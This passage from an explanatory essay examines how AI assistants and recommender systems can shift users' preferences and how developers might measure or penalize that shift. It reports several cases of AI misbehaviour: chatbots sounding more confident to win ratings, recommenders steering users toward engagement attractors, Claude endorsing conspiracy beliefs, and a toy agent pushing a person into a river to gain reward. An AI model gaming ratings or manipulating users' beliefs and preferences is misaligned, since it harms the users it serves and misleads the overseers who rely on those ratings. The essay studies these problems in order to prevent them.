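The alternative has to be feasible. Comparing the assistant's calendar with one that has no meetings and dinner with friends every night is pointless if the user would have lost her job by following it. Better alternatives are the assistant's own second choice, or the calendar the user's old software would have made from the same invitations. The developer should decide how to choose alternatives before seeing any ratings, because picking weak ones could make almost any assistant look good.

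The developer then describes both calendars with the same features, in the same format and at the same length. This is difficult because the user's real months included cancelled meetings and a dinner that went badly, while the alternative is only a plan in which nothing has gone wrong. She can use similar users' calendars to see how often such things happen and add them to the alternative at a similar rate.

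As in a trial with control users, she also hides which calendar the user had, where possible, and includes pairs of calendars from other people.

Presentation order can strongly affect which option people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. The developer should therefore show the assistant's calendar first to a random half of users and second to the rest. If 60% choose it when it comes first and 44% when it comes second, the average of 52% is a fairer estimate than either figure.

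Finally, she asks the user which calendar they would rather have had. She doesn't ask for a satisfaction score because it could rise through scale recalibration alone.

Some users will choose without having a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct an opinion on the spot, especially about values. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. As with trade-off questions, asking twice, ideally with the order reversed, helps to find such users. It is better to count those who change their answer as having no clear preference than to drop them, since some may find the two calendars about equally good.

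### What a comparison can catch

The user still chooses by her current preferences. Her calendar scores 8 for work and 3 for friends, which makes 5.0 by her baseline weights and 7.0 by her current ones. Here is how three alternatives compare with it:

| Alternative (work, friends) | Lead over her calendar, baseline preferences | Lead over her calendar, current preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
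| 7, 7 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | +0.6 | −1.8 |

The method works best on the 8-and-6 calendar. The assistant could have kept more of the user's dinners without harming her work, and she would have wanted that before she used the assistant and still wants it now. She rated her own calendar 7.0 only because she didn't know a better one was possible.

The method fails with the 7-and-7 calendar. It is two points better by her baseline preferences, but she now can't choose between the two. She firmly rejects the 5-and-6 calendar, which she would once have preferred. Adding more dinners to it wouldn't change her mind, because friends now have a weight of only 0.2. To make up the deficit of 1.8 points, its score for friends would have to rise by 9 points to 15, which is above the maximum of 10.

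A user's answer is therefore more informative when she prefers the alternative. If her preferences have moved toward what the assistant gave her and she still prefers the alternative, her baseline preferences would favor it even more strongly. If she prefers what she got, the assistant may have served her well or changed what she wants.

### How hindsight simulation works

Letting every rater live with an outcome would take months and could do real harm if the advice was bad. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcome and show it to the rater, a method they call hindsight simulation.

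In their shopping task, a language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens after the shopper decides, such as her finding out whether the television has the resolution she needed. The rater compares the service at two stores and picks the better one only after this simulation. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

The reason for simulating the outcome is easiest to see from two ways of valuing the same conversation. Simplified to a single purchase, they are:

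foresight value = Σ (probability the user gives an outcome × its utility to her)

hindsight value = Σ (probability the world model gives an outcome × its utility to her)

Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot has assured her that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure it does. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the world model gives only a 20% chance of 8K resolution, the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

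The chatbot can raise the foresight value by sounding more confident, but not the hindsight value, because the researchers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. It can improve the hindsight value only by getting the shopper to buy something better. The world model can make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues replaced a large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the average purchase score after training was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate feedback.

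But both formulas use the same utilities. Suppose the chatbot persuades the shopper, without lying about the television, that resolution hardly matters. An ordinary 4K set is now worth +1 to her, and a rater who shares her new view will approve of the purchase with or without hindsight. Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulated period gets longer, a rater's choices come closer to those of someone who could see the whole future. That proof also assumes fixed preferences, so it provides no guarantee against a chatbot that changes them.

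### The study with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. For each scenario, they randomly assigned ten people to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten to one trained with hindsight simulation. The researchers gave each participant a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

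| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (purchase score) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share of purchases returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people saw the outcome, their ratings showed almost no sign that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback was much worse. Afterwards, its rating fell by more than a point, while the other chatbot's barely changed. This is good evidence that showing people outcomes corrects false expectations, and that training on informed ratings makes a chatbot more honest about products.

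The study provides very little evidence about adapted preferences. The researchers assigned the requirements and scored every purchase by them, so participants' own tastes hardly affected the scores. The typical participant also finished in under five minutes. A chatbot that slowly taught its customers to want less could have scored well on all four measures in the table.

Buyers also learned only about the product they had chosen, so someone who overpaid for a suitable product had no way to find out. The simulations had the same problem. In one, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on offer had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight about only the purchased item mentioned just the $950 model, which the customer bought. Because it met her requirement, she would have concluded in hindsight that she had chosen well. Liang and colleagues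 attribute this failure to the lack of information about the other products. They also tried a version that gave the rater full information, which brought satisfaction and the purchase score closer together.

### When people revise their ratings in daily life

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed people using chatbots for their own purposes. They built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a chatbot's response soon after a conversation about, say, travel or shopping. The extension then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it shows them the old response and prompts them to rate it again.

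Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and 71 of these received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. People revised their trust in the response 40 times, lowering it 32 times. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.045). Ratings of relevance changed more often, but in both directions, and did not change significantly overall.

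Trust was the only one of five dimensions to reach statistical significance. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. The finding is weak evidence on its own, but it is worth following up with more people.

The reasons people gave are more informative. One participant told her colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so she became more critical. Taking part in the study seems to have changed the standard she applied.

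BITE had no control group, so it cannot show how much each of these processes contributed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell better judgment apart from changed expectations or hindsight bias (the feeling, after learning how something turned out, that we knew it all along). The overall 0.38-point fall in trust doesn't rule out adaptation either, because learning might have lowered trust by 1.0 point while growing attachment to the chatbot raised it by 0.62.

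A larger study could separate some of these causes by asking new people to rate the same responses and giving a random half of them the facts that users discovered later. If those facts lower the newcomers' trust as much as the users' trust fell, learning is enough to explain the change. If users end up more favorable than newcomers who know the same facts, adaptation becomes a plausible explanation, although the two groups may already have differed. The study should also show people a different response they could have received, because BITE covers only the one they got.

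### Imagining how another life would feel

It is harder for the scheduling user to say what six months of a different life would have been like than to compare two televisions from a list of their features. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. According to *Biased Affective Forecasting*, people usually predict correctly whether an experience will feel good or bad, but their predictions still often differ from what they later feel.

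Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies of illness. *Decision-making strategies* cites a study in which healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. In another study, people rated life with a colostomy, in which surgeons reroute the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. People without one estimated it at 0.80, while patients rated it at 0.92.

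According to one explanation in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, people who imagine a disability focus on what would change and forget how much would stay the same. They also underestimate how far they would adapt. The scheduling user could make the same mistakes when imagining a calendar with fewer meetings. She might picture the projects she would have lost and overlook how content she would have become without them.

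The errors sometimes make the imagined life look better than it turns out to be. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed patients with spinal cord injuries who predicted how they would rate their own health later. They expected their ratings to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but the ratings rose by only 0.06. A developer therefore can't correct the errors by adding a constant to the rating of every unexperienced alternative.

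Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap between patients' and healthy people's health ratings is real. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of it came from how researchers measure health. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* accepts that patients may use rating scales differently but concludes that this can't be the main explanation. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affects how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions. This matters because a comparison cancels out only a change that affects every score equally, so it doesn't remove a change that makes one dinner a month and four dinners a month seem more alike to the user.

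Prompting might help, since *Decision-making strategies* reports that the gap narrows when researchers draw people's attention to how they could adapt to an illness. The same technique may help a user predict how content she would have been with another calendar. But a developer should be careful with it, because it also encourages her to count adaptation as a benefit, and the developer is trying to remove adaptation from the rating. Asking which life she would choose is safer than asking how happy each would make her.

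A developer can check how well a particular user imagines unfamiliar experiences. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* proposes using affective forecasting to measure how well people can imagine an experience they haven't had, such as becoming a parent. The scheduling user could predict how a quieter month will feel, live through it, and report how it felt. If her predictions are usually far off, her comparisons deserve less weight, at least where they depend on how a calendar would feel to live with.

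### Attachment to the outcome one has

People often value a thing more once they own it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and it usually shows up as owners asking more to give something up than other people would pay to get it. Being unable to exchange a thing may also make people like it more. Gilbert and Ebert's students all owned the print they had kept, but those who could no longer swap it liked it more than those who still could.

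Something similar seems to happen with far more serious outcomes. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy and found that those with a permanent colostomy adapted but those with a temporary one did not. The temporary patients seemed to have better prospects, but the hope of getting their old lives back may have kept them from adjusting.

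A user asked whether she would swap her calendar of the past six months for one she has seen only on paper is in much the same position as the owners. Attachment can also distort a comparison between treated and control users. Suppose it adds half a point to each user's rating of the calendar she lived with. Treated users, who would otherwise prefer the assistant's calendar by 1.8 points, now prefer it by 2.3. Control users, who would otherwise be indifferent, now prefer the alternative by 0.5. The gap between the groups grows from 1.8 to 2.8 points, so a developer who overlooks attachment will overestimate how much the assistant changed people's preferences.

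The developer can remove much of this effect by hiding which calendar was whose or by asking about other people's calendars. If neither is possible, they can ask the user to choose for a future year in which she has neither calendar yet. The choice is then less like giving something up, but her current plans can also influence it, so this method works best when the next year will probably resemble the last.

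### Defending a choice after the fact

Users also have reasons to defend what they accepted, and may do so sincerely. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had selected it. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

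These texts were unfamiliar and mattered little to the people judging them. Wu notes that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people detected a third to a half of swaps at the time, and someone would surely notice if a developer swapped half a year of her life. Some participants who reported no swap also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they reported. Even so, the experiment is a strong argument for not telling a user which calendar she accepted before she compares them, because she may explain fluently why hers is better when she would have said the same of either.

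Asking for reasons can also affect later answers. According to Wu, earlier experiments with swapped photographs of faces found that the false choice influenced people's later choices. The developer should therefore collect every comparison before asking anyone to explain, and treat the explanations as clues about what a user knows. If a user says she prefers her calendar because her friends are always busy in the evenings, the developer can check whether that is true.

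### What regret can reveal

A simpler approach would be to skip the comparison and ask people whether they regret following the system's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people would answer. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for signs that Claude had distorted users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

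In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and said the words didn't sound like them. In another group of similar size, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

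The approval ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which the user adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations that led to actions against the user's own values received a much lower share, partly because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret. The high approval of conversations that spread false beliefs is harder to attribute to how the researchers identified them.

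False beliefs differ from adapted preferences, but both can prevent regret for a similar reason. A user regrets a message because she can compare it with what she would have said. If the system has changed the belief or preference behind that comparison, she may see nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against taking this as a sign that there were none. They could see only what users said within a single conversation, and a person whose values have drifted may take years to notice.

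A developer can therefore treat widespread regret as an alarm, but she learns much less if few users report any.

### Judges who have lived both outcomes

If people are bad at imagining other lives, one option is to ask people who have lived them. In 1861, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both and accepting what all or almost all of them prefer. For the two calendars, the judges would be people who had lived with each for some months.

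Research on colostomies again comes close to testing this. *Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. It used a time trade-off, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a condition. Someone who considers nine years in good health as good as ten with a colostomy values life with a colostomy at 0.9. Patients whose colostomies had been reversed gave much lower values than those who still had them.

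Most current patients had presumably lived without a colostomy too, so both groups had lived both with and without one. They still disagreed, and Mill's test offers no way to decide between them. Current patients may have adapted, or former patients may remember the colostomy as worse than it was. The former patients may also have had a worse time, because their colostomies turned out to be reversible, and Smith and colleagues found that people don't adapt to temporary colostomies.

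People judging a state they are no longer in may misremember it. The patients with spinal cord injuries rated their own health slightly lower at the third interview than at the second (by 0.02), but at the third they remembered an improvement of 0.06. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, but the example shows how a judge can misremember the direction of a change over a fairly short period.

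Varying the order in which judges live the two lives is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't solve the main problem with an AI system. Every judge who meets Mill's condition has used the assistant, so no order produces the answer of someone it hasn't influenced. Suppose half of the judges have the assistant's calendar first, and their weight on work falls from 0.8 to 0.65 during the months without it. They prefer the assistant's calendar by 6 × 0.65 − 3 = 0.9 points. The other half have it second, so they judge it with a weight of 0.8 and prefer it by 1.8 points. The average is 1.35, whereas people who have never used the assistant see no difference between the calendars.

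Mill thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have often lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones, so their choice doesn't count against his test. A developer could likewise insist on judges who can still enjoy both kinds of evening. But then she has to decide who has lost that capacity and who has found something better, and she can't tell from the judges' preferences.

Health economists have long had a similar argument about whether patients or the general public should value health conditions. *Whom should we ask?* collects the reasons on both sides. One reason for asking the public is that patients adapt and may therefore overrate life with an illness. Another draws on the example of the "happy slave", who is content and even prefers slavery, though most people would deny that this makes slavery good for him.

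A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by asking the two groups different questions. People who have lived with a calendar know best what it involves, such as how tired they were by Friday and whether a work lunch was any substitute for dinner with a friend. People the assistant hasn't affected can say how much each of those things matters. If there is no unaffected group to compare with current users, the developer can look for judges who had both a crowded and a quieter calendar in earlier jobs, before they used any assistant. Those jobs will also have shaped their preferences, but the assistant being rated will not have.

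## Penalizing preference shifts in training

The corrections so far change how a developer interprets a rating, but they don't change the behavior that earned it. A developer who also trains the system can add a shift penalty to the training objective, which lowers the score of a policy whose results look good only by the preferences the policy induced.

Training the scheduling assistant on the user's later rating rewards the lopsided calendar (8 for work, 3 for friends) and the balanced one (7 for both) equally, at 7.0. A shift penalty breaks this tie by leaving the balanced calendar's reward unchanged and lowering the lopsided calendar's, because the lopsided calendar scores only 5.0 under her baseline preferences and 5.5 under her untreated ones.

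Errors in corrected ratings matter more in training than in a report. A rating that is a point too high misleads a reader of the report by a point. In training, the system tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well, so it can end up favoring behaviors whose ratings are too high. The developer also can't rely on a control group, because a policy still in training has no users, so she has to predict how it would change their preferences.

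Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed a way to penalize preference shifts in training in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), two years before the paper about Bob and Derek. Their recommender repeatedly shows a user a slate (a list of items), and she picks one. Her engagement with an item is the inner product of her preferences and the item's attributes, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

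### Inferring preferences from choices

The method starts from records that platforms already hold: which slates each user saw and which items she picked. To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the slate) × *e*^(β × engagement)

Here β sets how consistently the user picks what she likes. At β = 0 her preferences don't affect her choices, and at a very high β she nearly always picks her favorite.

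Suppose half of the evening plans that an assistant offers are work events and half are dinners, and the user's engagement is 0.4 higher with a work event than with a dinner. If β is 1, she picks the work event 60% of the time. If β is 4, she picks it 83% of the time. A developer who sees 83% but assumes that β is 1 will estimate the difference in engagement as 1.6, four times its true size. The same picks could come from a mild preference that she follows consistently or a strong one that she follows erratically, so the developer can't infer anything about her preferences without assuming something about β.

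Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on the records. The network estimates a user's current preferences from everything she has seen and picked so far, and the choice model uses that estimate to predict her next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual picks. Because preferences change along the way, the network has to learn how they change to predict well. Earlier simulations of recommenders used hand-written rules for how preferences change.

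A developer can partly check the choice model on real data. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a wrong choice model, the network predicted new picks less accurately, so a developer could try several and keep the one that predicts best. But accurate predictions don't prove that the inferred preferences are right, since different preferences can lead to the same picks.

### Simulating users under a new policy

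The network can then simulate users. The developer gives it one user's history, lets the new policy choose the next slate, samples the user's pick from the network's predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the pick to the history, and repeats. The average of many such runs estimates how the user's preferences would develop under the new policy, before anyone has deployed it.

Carroll and colleagues score every simulated pick by the user's preferences at that step, her initial preferences from before the first step, and her natural preferences, which are those she would have had by that step if a random recommender had chosen her slates. They treat natural preferences much like untreated preferences. To estimate natural preferences for a user who already has a history, they infer her initial preferences from her later picks, then simulate her from the beginning with random slates.

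Ideally, they would compare users with someone who could look through the whole catalogue and decide for herself how her tastes should develop. No such person exists, so they settle for a random recommender, which at least does not steer. But what a random recommender shows depends on the catalogue. In their simulation, the content covers every taste equally. If 70% of a real catalogue were clickbait, a random recommender would serve 70% clickbait, and a growing taste for clickbait would count as natural. Similarly, a calendar assistant that accepted invitations at random would favor whoever sends the most. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) endorses penalizing the wrong kind of shift but criticizes random recommendations as a weak way to define the right kind. The developer of an assistant would probably do better to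 simulate the software her users had before.

### From a distance to a training objective

Let *C*, *I* and *N* be the total engagement with a policy's picks, judged by current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between the preferences a policy induces and each of the other two as

distance from initial = *C* − *I*

distance from natural = *C* − *N*

A distance is large when users like their picks by the preferences the policy gave them but would not have liked them otherwise. It can also be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. The penalized objective starts from *C* and subtracts the first distance times a penalty *a* and the second times a penalty *b*:

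*C* − *a*(*C* − *I*) − *b*(*C* − *N*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*C* + *aI* + *bN*

The penalized objective is therefore a weighted average of the three scores. As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, dividing everything by 1 − *a* − *b* leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use in training:

*C* + [*a* ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)]*I* + [*b* ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)]*N*

The three terms have equal weight, so both fractions equal 1. This means *a* and *b* each equal 1 − *a* − *b*, so the penalty on each distance is one third. With these penalties, the lopsided calendar scores (7.0 + 5.0 + 5.5) ÷ 3 = 5.83, and the balanced one still scores 7.0.

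The penalties also need to be small enough that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If the sum is 1, current preferences drop out of the objective, and if it is higher, the system gains by making users dislike what they have picked. Implementations should follow the formula rather than the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which adds the distance that the objective subtracts.

### What the penalty did in a simulation

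Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. Engagement is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so total engagement over ten steps is at most 10. Users start out with preferences near 130 degrees. They tend to adopt preferences that would let them enjoy the content they expect to see. They expect to see more of whatever dominated the last slate.

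The simulation also has two attractors. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose more consistently than others nearby, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The effect is much stronger at 270 degrees, where β is 4, than at 80 degrees, where it is 1. With random slates, users tend to drift toward 80 degrees, but a recommender that plans ahead can get more engagement by moving them to 270.

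Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 user histories of 10 steps each, and used 7,500 to train the network and the rest to check it. The recommender could choose among only six kinds of slate, and each policy took less than half an hour to train on a laptop. Some policies looked one step ahead, while others used reinforcement learning to maximize the total over the long run. In the first test, the researchers used the users' exact dynamics for both training and scoring, so that errors in the learned network could not affect the results.

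| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run policy without a penalty earned the most engagement, but only when judged by the preferences it had induced. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270 degrees is 140 degrees away from where she started, so it would score −0.77 by her initial preferences. With the penalty, the long-run policy led users to items they liked by all three sets of preferences. Its distance from the initial preferences was negative (−0.93) because its picks suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

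The penalty reduced the long-run policy's engagement by 2.21 points, or 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might consider it large. Among the policies that optimized only one step ahead, the penalty happened to raise engagement. This is weak evidence that the penalty can help without reducing engagement, because these policies don't account for how their slates affect later steps, and the researchers describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

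The experiment shows that the method can work where the problem exists. It provides no evidence that the problem is common, because Carroll and colleagues placed the attractors so that a long-run policy would gain by shifting preferences.

### How strong the penalty has to be

The penalized policy's lead of 16.05 to 6.33 depends on adding the three scores with equal weight. If the scores by initial and natural preferences each get a weight of *w* instead, the long-run policy without a penalty scores 7.49 − 1.17*w*, and the one with a penalty scores 5.28 + 10.78*w*. They are equal when *w* = 2.21 ÷ 11.95, or about 0.18. The penalized policy scores higher at any larger weight, so a developer who cares even moderately about users' earlier preferences would choose it. In the original formula, this threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.135 on each distance.

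The threshold is low because the unpenalized policy changed users so drastically. A subtler shift takes a much stronger penalty to deter. Suppose the scheduling assistant can produce the calendar that scores 8 and 3 while moving the user's weight on work to 0.8. Or it can produce the one that scores 5 and 6 and leave her alone, in which case her weight drifts to 0.5. The two options score

8-and-3 calendar: 7.0 + *w*(5.0 + 5.5)

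5-and-6 calendar: 5.5 + *w*(5.6 + 5.5)

With equal weights, the totals are 17.5 and 16.6, so the assistant still scores higher by changing her preferences. Her induced preferences favor the lopsided calendar by 1.5 points, her baseline preferences favor the other calendar by only 0.6, and her untreated preferences favor neither. The other calendar scores higher only if *w* is above 2.5, which requires a penalty of about 0.42 on each distance when the ceiling is 0.5.

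Like Pettigrew's average of a person's selves, the penalized objective gives some weight to preferences the system created, so strong enough induced enthusiasm can outweigh any objection. Equal weights would protect Bob from the conspiracy content, because after his conversion each step of it earns 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him alone earns 30. But if the converted Bob rated the content 300, each step would earn 100, and the system would convert him. A developer should therefore train with several penalties and compare the resulting policies' behavior before choosing one.

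### When the user model is wrong

A real developer doesn't know her users' exact dynamics and has to use the learned network. Carroll and colleagues ran two tests of how much this matters. They used the network to score the long-run policies from the first experiment, and trained new policies entirely on users that the network simulated. Each cell below gives the true score, then the network's estimate.

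| Long-run policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Exact dynamics, penalty | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Learned network, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Learned network, penalty | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

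In the first row, the network's estimates have the wrong sign for both initial and natural preferences. The estimates, 1.28 and 2.05, suggest that users would on balance have liked these items without the policy's influence. In fact, users would have been close to indifferent by their initial preferences and would have disliked the items by their natural ones. The estimates capture only 57% of the policy's distance from the initial preferences and 41% of its distance from the natural ones. They also show the penalized policy losing only 0.16 points of engagement, when it actually loses 2.21.

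The network does rank both penalized policies far above both unpenalized ones, and training depends mostly on that ranking. The penalized policy trained only on simulated users reached a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 possible with exact dynamics. An inaccurate model of users can therefore still guide training in roughly the right direction.

The network is less reliable for finer comparisons. It scores the penalized policy trained on simulated users above the one trained on exact dynamics, 15.15 to 14.87, but the true order is the reverse. One reversal by a small margin is weak evidence, but this kind of error is to be expected because training inside a simulation rewards a policy for exploiting the simulation's mistakes. A developer can use such a network to choose between very different policies but shouldn't use it to certify that one of them is harmless.

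The network also had unusually helpful data. Half of the histories came from a recommender that chose slates at random from a fixed set, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. The researchers deliberately made both similar to the random recommender that serves as the baseline. Most platforms' records come from recommenders built to increase engagement, so a network trained on them would have much less evidence of how random slates affect people. Even with the helpful data, the network in the study did somewhat worse at estimating natural preferences than at its other tasks. A platform could improve its data by giving a small, randomly chosen group of users random slates for a while. This control group's picks would show how preferences actually develop under the baseline.

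### Shifts that escape the penalty

Some preference shifts don't show up in the user's picks. If the assistant stops offering dinners, the user has no chance to show whether she still wants them. Her picks show which work events she likes best, but not whether she misses her friends or has stopped caring about them. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that what they call preferences only explains choices in the moment, not what people want in the long term. A user could keep picking the same things each day while her view of a good life changed completely.

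Other shifts go unpenalized because the user's picks remain acceptable by her earlier preferences. If the assistant gives her the balanced calendar and also moves her weight on work from 0.5 to 0.8, the calendar rates 7.0 by every standard and both distances are zero. Her rating isn't contaminated either, so a developer who cares only about accurate ratings may see no problem. But she would now approve of a much more lopsided calendar, and if she switches to another assistant, its developer will record 0.8 as her baseline.

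The limit on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose would catch this case. It applies to the shift, which is 0.3 here, regardless of how anyone would rate the outcome. A system also can't make up for a large shift by producing a lot of engagement. But the limit also restricts changes that never make anyone worse off.

### Changes it punishes wrongly

The same penalty discourages an assistant from helping people discover things they would come to like. Suppose a user would eventually rate leading a team 9, but would rate it only 4 under her initial preferences and 4 under her natural ones. If the three ratings are weighted equally, leading a team scores (9 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 5.67. A routine project that she would rate 6 under all three sets of preferences scores 6, so the assistant learns to suggest the routine project.

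New information causes a related error. If the user picks fewer dinners only because she has learned that her friendships don't depend on them, the network still counts this as a preference shift. The penalty then discourages the assistant from telling her things that would change her plans.

Carroll and colleagues treat initial and natural preferences as two examples of safe shifts, which are changes that a developer trusts not to be a serious problem. They expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so they accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies. They also warn that penalizing only the distance from initial preferences would encourage lock-in.

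*Solutions to preference manipulation* criticizes such methods for ignoring meta-preferences, people's preferences about what to prefer. Some users welcome the way a recommender changes their taste, and a developer can't tell a welcome shift from an unwelcome one without learning what users think about it. The developer could ask users before they start using the system. If a user says she would like to care more about exercise, the developer could add the preferences she hopes to have as another safe shift. The method can include more terms of this kind, though it would need some way to estimate those preferences.

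### Removing the incentive instead

A developer can also compute the reward as if the system's actions had no effect on the user's preferences, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes. An assistant that manages a user's calendar can raise its reward along two causal paths. It can change the calendar, which she then rates, or it can change her preferences, which changes how she rates the calendar. A path-specific objective counts only the first path. It calculates her rating, and so the reward, from the preferences she would have had if the system had taken some default action, so an assistant that maximizes this objective gains nothing by changing her preferences.

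If the default leaves the user's weight on work at 0.5, the lopsided calendar earns 5.5 whether or not the assistant has moved her to 0.8. It no longer gets the extra 1.5 points from the shift in her preferences, so the balanced calendar wins with 7.0. The path-specific objective is close to Carroll and colleagues' formula with all the weight on natural preferences, and in their 2024 paper they count both methods as versions of natural-shift reward. But their formula scores the picks users would make after the system has changed them. The path-specific objective uses the default preferences to determine the picks as well as to score them, so a system can't gain by making people's choices more predictable.

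Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the replacement preferences. The developer can simulate a policy she trusts, apply a rule for how such preferences usually change, or freeze them as they are at the time of the decision. Simulation is the most principled option but needs a good model of users. Freezing is the simplest, and it works best when preferences would not have changed much anyway.

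In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to earn the 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, whatever the agent does. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, even when its own random slip caused the fall.

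In the calendar example, the objective gives the assistant no reason to make the user care more about work. But if its scheduling happens to have that effect, and the developer updates the frozen preferences to the user's current ones at each decision, the assistant will then act on the changed preferences, and small accidental shifts can add up. The shift penalty would still include these shifts, because one of its scores always uses the user's preferences from the first day.

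Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of drift in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where people grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. They did not stop the change, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation that is enough to make them like it more. Even completely random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, which is another reason to doubt that a random recommender shows how people would develop if left alone.

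Removing the incentive therefore protects users only if their preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this stability is hard to prove, and give an example where it would be absent. If the content that most interests someone also radicalizes him, a recommender will radicalize him even if it has no incentive to change his preferences.

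Their method also needs a simulation or strong assumptions about users. They note that experiments cannot in general identify the quantity the objective requires when effects extend over more than one step. No real user lives through months of the assistant's calendars while keeping the preferences she would have had without the assistant. A developer can use a trial to learn how control users judge the finished calendar, but not how each week's schedule would have turned out if the assistant had changed the calendar but not the user's preferences.

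### Language models and real users

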